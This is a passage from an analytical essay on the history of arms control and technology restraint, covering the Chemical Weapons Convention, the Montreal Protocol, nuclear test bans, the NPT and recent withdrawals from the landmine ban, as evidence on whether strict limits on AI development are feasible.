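Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, killing roughly 90,000 soldiers by the usual estimate. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but let states make and store it, and many governments reserved the right to use it in retaliation. Italy later used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and against its Kurdish citizens, killing several thousand people at Halabja in 1988. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each stockpiled tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents.

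The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons themselves and requires members to destroy their stocks. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Inspectors watch declared weapons being destroyed and routinely visit chemical plants that could produce them.

Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter. It must let them inside the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of the request.

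George H. W. Bush, then vice-president, had proposed a tougher version in 1984, with inspections "anywhere, anytime". Once the Soviet Union accepted the principle of mandatory inspections in 1987, American officials began to worry about protecting their own secrets, and by 1991 the United States was asking for weaker rules. Governments had been able to demand unlimited access at little risk while they expected the other side to refuse.

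By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes. They came from eight countries, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. The two rivals therefore held nearly all of the declared stocks, and both finished destroying them years late. India had assured Pakistan in 1992 that it had no chemical weapons, but declared about 1,000 tonnes after joining the treaty, which suggests that the treaty also led to the disclosure of hidden weapons.

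The sceptic's argument about military value is strongest for chemical weapons. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and the wind can blow the gas back on the attacker. Both superpowers also had nuclear weapons to deter each other. In 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its ageing stockpile. The original plan was to replace some of those weapons with newer ones, which the treaty ruled out, but the United States would have destroyed much of its stockpile even without the treaty. Relations were also far better than in 1987, since the Soviet Union no longer existed when governments signed.

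Chemical weapons remained useful to a government willing to attack people who had no protection. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, joined the Convention within weeks and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but not everything he had. UN and OPCW investigators later found that his air force had dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, killing more than 80 people, and had attacked other towns with chlorine. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government promised to help inspectors find what was left.

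Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. The following March, according to British prosecutors, two Russian military intelligence officers used the nerve agent Novichok against the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. He survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. In 2020, laboratories found an agent of the same family in the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and in 2024 the United States accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies all these allegations. The AFP report *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) listed Russia, Syria, Myanmar and Iran as members suspected of hiding stocks. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not fully joined the treaty.

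Despite these suspicions, no member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. A government that asks for one may have to reveal how it learned of a site, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent. The treaty's strictest rule therefore did little to catch cheats, though it may have discouraged some states from cheating.

The evidence of cheating is strong, but it does not show that the treaty had no effect. Assad kept enough chemical weapons to kill civilians, and Russia apparently kept or made enough for assassinations, but both amounts are far less than the 40,000 tonnes Russia once had ready for a war. The Convention is also still in force, unlike the other two treaties.

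### What the three had in common

In each case, relations between the main rivals had begun to ease, though in 1922 and 1987 they were still preparing to fight each other. Political leaders also wanted to save money or reduce the danger, and were willing to disappoint their own admirals and generals to do it.

In these agreements, the main rivals each had weapons to give up. Hughes offered to scrap American ships along with British and Japanese ones. Gorbachev could get the Pershing IIs removed only by giving up the SS-20s, a bargain Moscow had rejected in 1981, before the American missiles arrived. Both superpowers had large chemical stocks. The Baruch Plan lacked this symmetry because only the United States had the bomb in 1946.

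The great powers also kept other ways to defend themselves. The naval powers still had between 10 and 22 capital ships each, as well as cruisers and carriers. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles but kept thousands of nuclear weapons on submarines, bombers and long-range missiles. Those weapons also made it safer to give up poison gas. A rival that cheated could gain an advantage but could not expect to win a war with the weapons it had hidden.

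## How weak agreements have become stronger, and how some have been abandoned

The INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered outright, but some other strict treaties started out weak. In 1985 governments that wanted to protect the ozone layer agreed only to study it. By 1992 they had agreed that within four years developed countries would stop making the main chemicals that destroy it. A critic could correctly have said in 1985 that the feasible measures were too weak and the effective ones infeasible, but that stopped being true within a few years.

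### The ozone treaties

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research but set no limit on any chemical.

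Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set the first limits, although scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. UNEP, the UN's environment agency, lists five later amendments. These were the main steps for developed countries:

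| | What developed countries agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | Cooperate on research |
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve their use of five CFCs by the late 1990s and freeze halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End both by 1996 and cap methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| Montreal, 1997 | End most uses of methyl bromide by 2005 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Control the production of HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs, which do less damage to ozone |
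| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs, later substitutes that warm the climate, by 85% by 2036 |

In 2007 members also agreed to phase out HCFCs faster, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Developing countries had later deadlines throughout.

The cuts agreed in 1987 were politically feasible but too weak to solve the problem. In a 1996 paper in *Nature*, Slaper and colleagues estimated that skin cancer rates could have quadrupled by 2100 without a treaty and doubled under the original Protocol. They estimated that under the stricter 1992 deadlines, rates would peak at about 10% above normal.

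Governments went further partly because the evidence improved. Weeks after the Montreal meeting, scientists who had flown instruments through the Antarctic ozone hole announced that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone. In March 1988 a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, where most CFC users lived. Within days the American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them.

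DuPont could make that promise because it expected to sell the replacements. It had studied substitutes in the 1970s but stopped because they would cost more than CFCs and no law required anyone to buy them. The Protocol's limits created a market for them. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to persuade or monitor, and those companies were well placed to make the substitutes. The industry was also fairly small. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) puts the CFC market at around $10 billion and contrasts it with the $4 trillion value of the chipmaker Nvidia. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it compares an industry's sales with a company's market value, but the AI industry is certainly much larger.

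The Protocol also made it costly to stay out. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and a later annex extended the trade rules to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that exported refrigerators could lose its customers by refusing to join. China and India had stayed out in 1987 because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 developed countries agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost to developing countries of switching away from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

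If members of the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to bring forward the deadline for a chemical it already covers, and the new deadline binds every member. Only adding new chemicals requires an amendment that each government must ratify. Few arms treaties let a majority impose stricter limits on the other members.

Verification was unusually easy too, because anyone with the right instruments can sample the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, so nobody had to inspect a factory there to discover the violation. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

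By the early 2020s, members of the Montreal Protocol had ended about 99% of their production and use of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. The treaty's scientific advisers expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

Ozone was an easier problem than disarmament in one important way, because the United States, one of the largest users of CFCs, stood to gain by cutting them alone. The Environmental Protection Agency calculated in the 1980s that the benefits to the country would far exceed the costs, even if no other country followed. Barrett's model does not cover this case, because it assumes that no state gains by restraining itself alone. A country that gave up CFCs also would not be vulnerable to one that kept them.

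### The Partial Test Ban

Nuclear tests also did visible harm. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, with radioactive ash, and one of them died. By the early 1960s researchers had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's teeth.

American, British and Soviet negotiators began discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and in August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It prohibited tests only in the atmosphere,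 in space and under water, where each side could detect them without entering the other's territory.

Radioactive fallout declined sharply, although France and China, which had not signed the treaty, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race, because testing moved underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

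A complete ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, did not open for signature until 1996 and is still not in force. Verification has improved a great deal in the meantime, and the treaty's monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The remaining obstacle is that several governments, including the United States, have not ratified the treaty.

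### The NPT after Iraq

Ireland first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union later drafted most of the text together, since neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The resulting treaty, the NPT, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. France and China did not join until 1992.

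Members without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but in practice inspectors checked only the materials and plants that a government declared. Iraq exploited this while it was a member in good standing and inspectors were regularly visiting its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much greater powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha itself.

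The agency's members responded by strengthening the inspections. They confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites, and inspectors began testing dust and other samples for traces of secret nuclear work. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state reports on its whole nuclear industry and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Iran, which signed it in 2003, has never ratified it.

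Iraq's programme had shown that the old inspections were inadequate, and Iraq's defeat let governments study how it had evaded them. The stronger rules also required little of most members, which had no secret programme to hide. Vaynman and Volpe's work suggests that closer inspection of nuclear plants exposed few other secrets.

#### Forecasts of the 1960s

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and "15 or 20" by 1975. There were four at the time. In a secret memo the month before, the Pentagon had expected about eight more within ten years. By the end of 1975 only China and Israel had joined the four. India had tested a device but not yet built an arsenal. Today there are nine nuclear-armed states. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991.

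The NPT is not the only reason that so few countries have nuclear weapons. Kennedy was warning of what might happen "unless we are successful", so the number may have stayed small because governments heeded his warning, or he may have exaggerated the danger. Most countries never wanted a bomb. West Germany and Japan had less need of one because the United States protected them, and American pressure helped to end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s. Argentina and Brazil reassured each other through a joint inspection agency they set up in 1991, before either had joined the NPT. But the treaty made American pressure easier to justify.

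India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. In 1995 members made the treaty permanent, even though the nuclear powers had set no date for disarmament. Countries that wanted faster disarmament thereby gave up their best chance to threaten to let the treaty expire. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the treaty now has 191 parties and that a third review conference in a row failed to agree on a final document.

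### The landmine ban

Antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on them or trips a wire, and they can remain dangerous for decades after a war. In May 1996 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban antipersonnel mines. At a conference in Ottawa that October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to return by the end of 1997 to sign one. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty that bans making, stockpiling, transferring and using antipersonnel mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

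ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report of the campaigners who helped bring about the ban, records that 94 members have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. More than 50 countries once produced antipersonnel mines. The report lists only 12 countries that have not ruled out making or acquiring them, and four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) that appear to be producing or developing them.

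The ban also seems to have influenced the United States. It stopped exporting the mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot explain that decision. But *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that for more than two decades after the treaty took effect, the United States produced no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It was also the largest funder of mine clearance. The norm restrained American presidents where they valued the mines least, since they kept the right to use them in Korea.

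Casualty figures are a poor measure of whether the Mine Ban Treaty works. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, make their own mines, and in 2024 those improvised mines caused more casualties than factory-made ones.

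### The countries that left

Five members decided in 2025 to leave the landmine ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. They were the first countries to leave the treaty, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had recently joined, so the treaty had 162 members after the withdrawals.

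All five departing countries are near Russia, which was never bound by the ban and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. They joined between 2003 and 2012 and began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025). In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, called Putin's Russia "the greatest long-term existential threat to Europe" (*Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*, The Brussels Times).

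The Finnish, Latvian and Estonian armed forces had recently seen less need for antipersonnel mines. The Finnish military said in 2022 that it did not regard them as critical. In January 2024 Latvia's commander said that more modern and efficient weapons could do the same job, and in December 2024 Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. ICBL-CMC cites these statements to question the official reasons. But armies can change their minds for good reasons as well as political ones. FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, examines Finland's decision in *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?") and puts most weight on new assessments of Russian tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine. It also points to political shifts in Finland and the United States.

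The treaty's exit rule may have encouraged these countries to leave early. A withdrawal takes six months, and if the country is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. A government that thinks it might need mines in a future war therefore has to leave while it is at peace. Finland's prime minister said in April 2025 that his country faced no immediate military threat. Ukraine, which could not leave while at war, told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this.

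The five countries that left the landmine ban have so far faced few consequences. The other members expressed "regret", and the campaigners themselves described the public reaction as fairly muted. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals needlessly put civilians at risk. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the landmine ban has no trade penalties for non-members.

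But the ban did slow the return of mines. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined. Its army now wants to buy a million new ones from Finnish companies for about €100 million, and hopes that production will start in 2028, about two years after Finland's withdrawal, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). Finland could import mines sooner. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports that Lithuania also planned to buy or make mines after leaving.

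The United States has also loosened its policy on antipersonnel mines. It sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and in December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the limits on where American forces could use them.

Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in 2008 and which was inspired by the landmine treaty, according to MAG (2026). The convention bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and on 6 March 2025 the country became the first member to withdraw. The government argued that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine and that Lithuania needed every effective weapon to repel an invasion. Lithuania had never had any cluster munitions, so the ban had made no practical difference to it until it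 began to want them. Twelve days after the withdrawal took effect, Lithuania and its neighbours announced that they wanted to leave the landmine ban too. Leaving the first treaty may have made it easier to leave the second, but the war in Ukraine could explain both decisions.

Russia had joined neither treaty, so its neighbours had accepted limits on their own weapons without getting any limits on Russia's in return. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a reason to keep to the INF Treaty, because if one broke it, the other could deploy its missiles again. When Finland left the landmine ban, Russia was already free to use as many mines as it liked.

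### Whether a weak first step helps or hinders

Some campaigners oppose weak treaties because they fear that governments will sign one and consider the problem dealt with. The Partial Test Ban is their best example. The historian Paul Boyer reports in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. Fallout had been the only part of the arms race that reached people's homes, and the treaty largely removed it. Protest faded while testing continued underground. Kennedy had won his military chiefs' support for the treaty partly by promising them a vigorous programme of underground tests.

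This argument assumes that a complete ban was within reach in 1963, which is doubtful. The two sides were still arguing over the number of inspections, and many senators distrusted even the partial treaty. If Kennedy had held out for a complete ban, he might have got no treaty and more fallout. Boyer names other reasons for the decline in protest, including the Vietnam War, which gave activists a more urgent cause.

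The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a weak agreement that became stronger. Its modest cuts to CFCs gave chemical companies a reason to develop substitutes, which made a complete ban cheaper. Companies that had to switch anyway could also gain from a rule that forced their competitors to do the same. Governments that insisted on a complete ban in 1987 would have been asking industry to give up CFCs before the substitutes were ready.

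Pressure for stronger action also continued under the Protocol. The Antarctic ozone hole returned each spring after 1987 and scientists kept measuring it, whereas the Partial Test Ban removed the harm that the public had noticed most. No single government can stop the members of the Montreal Protocol from bringing forward a deadline, but any amendment to the Partial Test Ban needs the consent of the United States, Britain and Russia, as the Soviet Union's successor. In January 1991 members met to consider extending the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain opposed this and the attempt failed.

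A weak agreement can also lead to a stronger one by disappointing people. The CCW's 1996 landmine rules fell so far short of what campaigners wanted that Canada and its allies negotiated outside the CCW, and they had a ban ready to sign 19 months later. They could do this because they were willing to go ahead without the largest military powers. Supporters of a complete nuclear test ban did not have that option, because a ban without the United States and the Soviet Union would not have covered most of the testing.

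## What the historical record shows when the cases are counted

Rivals accepted strict limits under the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and those limits worked, at least for a time. But a few examples cannot show how often this happens, and a critic can reply with failures such as the Kellogg-Briand Pact, so several researchers have compared many treaties or weapons at once.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

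Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest of these studies in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects among 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies. The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty).

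Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The team found no measurable overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Mathieu Poirier, one of the team, answered "Not really" to the title question of Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they included enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties also seemed to achieve less when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators weakened the text until everyone could accept it.

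These results suggest that a treaty many governments can easily accept will probably change little, which supports the second half of the feasibility objection. They do not support the first half, because researchers can evaluate only treaties that exist and so learn nothing about how often governments refuse strict ones. The finding on enforcement fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that deep agreements need penalties, and it implies that some agreements with penalties work.

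The study is a poor guide to arms control between two rivals, because it covered only treaties with more than two members. That excludes the INF Treaty and most other American-Soviet agreements. It also pooled five very different policy areas when testing oversight, so the result is weak evidence on whether inspectors can make a rival comply with a ban. A Z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence that an effect exists, not the size of the effect, so a tiny effect in a large dataset can have a higher Z-statistic than a big effect in a small one.

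Some of the results are hard to believe as causal claims. The treaty with the worst apparent effects, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may join human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. But almost every country joined this convention within a few years, so researchers had hardly any non-members for comparison.

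Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* overstates the study's scope by describing it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly how many treaties exist. Nobody has evaluated most of them, and Poirier and Hoffman say that some of the treaties without a proven effect may lack good studies.

The team also found larger effects when researchers measured from a government's signature than from its ratification, and none when they measured from the treaty's entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the legal obligation does. The same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties after deciding to change.

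### What NPT membership adds

The same difficulty affects attempts to measure what the NPT has achieved. A government that never wanted a bomb could join while giving up little, so members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. The ideal test would compare the real world with one in which the NPT never existed. Choosing the members by lottery would be nearly as good.

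Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, then matched members with non-members that closely resembled them in a given year. In this matched sample, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

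*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but expresses doubt that statistics can ever settle the question. Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated, though, that hidden differences between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Secrecy also makes it hard to date weapons programmes. And so few countries have built nuclear weapons that reclassifying one or two can change a study's conclusion.

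The treaty may also restrain governments that did not choose to join it. Leaders who inherit membership and want a bomb would have to hide their work from inspectors or expel the inspectors, and expelling them would alert other countries. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That is a good record, but it includes many countries that never tried to build them.

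Comparing members with non-members could also underestimate the treaty's effect. A country may decide against building a bomb because its neighbours have joined, even if it doesn't join itself. In Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison, that country would count as a non-member that showed restraint without the treaty.

If their estimate is roughly right, a strict limit has worked on a large scale. But the two rivals that drafted the NPT kept their own nuclear weapons, so the treaty is weaker evidence that rivals will accept strict limits on themselves.

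### Which weapons governments have given up

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare attempts at arms control from ancient India to the present. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained how states developed, built, deployed or used a weapon. They explain the outcomes by how desirable and how feasible arms control was. Desirability depends on how horrible the weapon seems, weighed against its military value. Feasibility, which they define more narrowly than critics of bans do, depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and check on one another, and how many states have to agree.

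Scharre and Lamberth's list includes 19 attempts at arms control from before the Cold War. Three are rules in ancient Hindu texts, and nobody knows whether armies obeyed them. Scharre and Lamberth class eight of the other 16 as at least broadly successful, three as short-lived and five as failures. The failures were a papal ban on crossbows, the 1899 ban on gas shells, a ban on bombing undefended towns, and two efforts to restrain submarines. Most of the successes banned weapons that cause particular kinds of injury, such as poisoned or expanding bullets, but still allowed armies to shoot people with ordinary bullets.

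Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a weapon's military value matters most to whether a ban succeeds, and that many successful bans cover weapons of little use. But they reject the stronger claim that states never give up a useful weapon. Most armies have done without gas, for example, even though the mere threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight.

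They also found that complete bans tend to last longer than rules about when an army may use a weapon. Any use of gas breaks a ban on gas. By contrast, governments that agreed to bomb only some targets, or to limit how submarines attacked merchant ships, widened their attacks once they were at war. A complete ban may therefore be easier to keep, even if it is harder to adopt, which is a problem for critics who assume that a stricter rule is always harder to sustain.

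Their method cannot separate restraint that a treaty caused from restraint that would have happened anyway. For example, they count the bans on weapons on the moon and in Antarctica as successes, although they acknowledge that such weapons had little military value. A ban can also make a weapon seem less valuable in hindsight, because armies that stop using it also stop improving it, and a later historian may decide that it was never much good.

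### Different ways of scoring success

In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, the political scientist Lippert scored 22 agreements from 1919 onwards on a scale from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (full success). The scores depend mainly on how long an agreement lasted and whether its members later went to war. By this measure, 13 agreements succeeded fully, four failed completely and five fell in between.

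His results are less encouraging for the kind of agreement the objection is about. Eight of the 22 agreements set national limits on weapons and involved rival great powers. Only two of the eight scored 1: the peace terms for the defeated Axis countries after the Second World War, and the 1990 settlement on Germany. Lippert thinks the first succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control. The INF Treaty came next with 0.6. The Washington Naval Treaty scored 0.4, and the London naval treaties scored 0.

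These are low scores for treaties that destroyed or prevented so many weapons. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe also scored 0.4, although its members scrapped tens of thousands of tanks, guns and other weapons. Lippert scores agreements on whether they kept rivals at peace, which is a much harder test than whether they reduced a particular danger. His scoring can also be generous. The 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia scored 1, although Russia never pulled its forces back to their pre-war positions as the plan required.

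Scholars disagree about whether arms control has succeeded partly because they disagree about why wars happen. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three views. People who blame influential groups within countries tend to favour disarmament, while those who blame the weapons themselves want a stable balance between the two sides. People who blame particular governments want agreements that give their own side an advantage over those governments. Scharre and Lamberth agree with Trachtenberg about what happened under the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but they differ over what it was supposed to do. Scharre and Lamberth class it as a success during the Cold War because both sides kept to its limits, while Trachtenberg treats it as a failure because the Soviet Union went on building offensive missiles.

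### Technologies abandoned without a treaty

Counting treaties misses cases in which governments or inventors gave up a technology on their own. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected dozens of candidate cases. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons meant to scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas estimates that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

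If each of today's nine nuclear-armed states had one programme, that would leave 22 to 29 programmes that ended without a lasting arsenal, or roughly three quarters of the total. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a programme. A cabinet that discussed a bomb and dropped the idea is very different from South Africa, which built six. Programmes counted as "abandoned" also ended for different reasons. Sweden gave up its plans voluntarily, whereas Iraq lost its programme after a war and years of forced inspections.

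Maas's cases are good evidence against the belief that people will inevitably build whatever they can. Officials at the time often expected the opposite of what happened. But many of the cases do not bear directly on the feasibility objection, because no rival had to agree to anything. Governments gave up nuclear-powered aircraft because of the cost and danger, and because long-range missiles made them unnecessary. Their decision to drop an aircraft they didn't want is weak evidence about whether two hostile governments would both give up something they do want.

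Japan's near-abandonment of firearms shows that giving up a weapon can depend heavily on having no serious enemy. From 1607 its new rulers brought gunmaking under central control and ordered very few guns, and the country did without modern firearms for about 250 years. It faced almost no foreign threat until American warships arrived in 1853, and then it rearmed quickly. Henry VIII of England restricted gun ownership to the rich in 1523, but 20 years later, when he was at war with France, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to own a gun.

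Maas is cautious about applying his findings to AI. Developers more easily abandon a technology that takes a long time to build, offers no profit along the way and belongs to a single institution, but AI largely lacks these features. He presents the survey as early work and says many of the cases need closer study.

### Weapons and information technologies

The kind of technology may matter as much as relations between governments. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) compared six physical, or "kinetic", technologies with three that move or process information. Aviation, spaceflight, nuclear fission and chemical and biological compounds all led to binding treaties. For the internet, radio and automation, she found informal cooperation at best. Diplomats have discussed cyberwarfare at the UN for years, for instance, but have agreed only on voluntary restraints and confidence-building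 measures. Dumbacher expects the same outcome for AGI because its harms would be less visible than an explosion and its uses more varied.

Nine technologies are too few to establish a rule, and two of them fit it poorly. Autonomous weapons are on Dumbacher's kinetic list, yet she can cite only a political declaration on them. Radio is on her other list, but governments have long allocated frequencies under binding international rules. Those rules exempt military radio, which supports her narrower point that states have not limited the military use of information technologies.

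Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspection is hardest where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian forms look alike, and this explanation fits most of the same evidence. If that is the real obstacle, a physical technology with the same features would be just as hard to control, and an information technology that depended on a few large, visible facilities might be easier.

### Cases missing from the record

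Treaties that fail in wartime are easy to remember. Most histories of the First World War mention gas, but few people have heard of weapons that never got past the design stage. Maas argues that this leads people to underestimate restraint. Historians may also assume that a weapon went unbuilt because it would not have worked, when officials rejected it because of the risk or a treaty.

Treaty proposals go missing from the record in the same way. If officials judge a ban hopeless and never draft it, it does not appear in any list of failures, and the success rate of the remaining proposals looks too high. Even the recorded efforts produced few lasting results, although Scharre and Lamberth list 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which leading military powers met to discuss arms control.

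Counting cases can also bias the results against treaties, because governments seek them most urgently where the danger is greatest. Countries that sign arms treaties with each other are more likely to fight than pairs like Portugal and New Zealand, which have never needed one. A study that only counted later wars could therefore make arms control look harmful even if it reduced the risk of war.

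### The main episodes compared

The table lists the main attempts at restraint, from the balloon ban of 1899 to the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. An asterisk marks an entry that historians or policy analysts seriously dispute. "Strict" means a binding limit on important capabilities that other states could check and respond to.

| Measure | Strict? | Included the main rivals? | Adopted? | Reduced the danger? | Duration |
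|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon bombing ban, 1899 | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Five years; renewed in 1907 without several powers |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Yes* | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Until 1936 |
| Kellogg-Briand Pact, 1928 | No | Yes | Yes | Not at first; later effect disputed* | Still in force |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Fallout, yes; arms race, hardly | Still in force |
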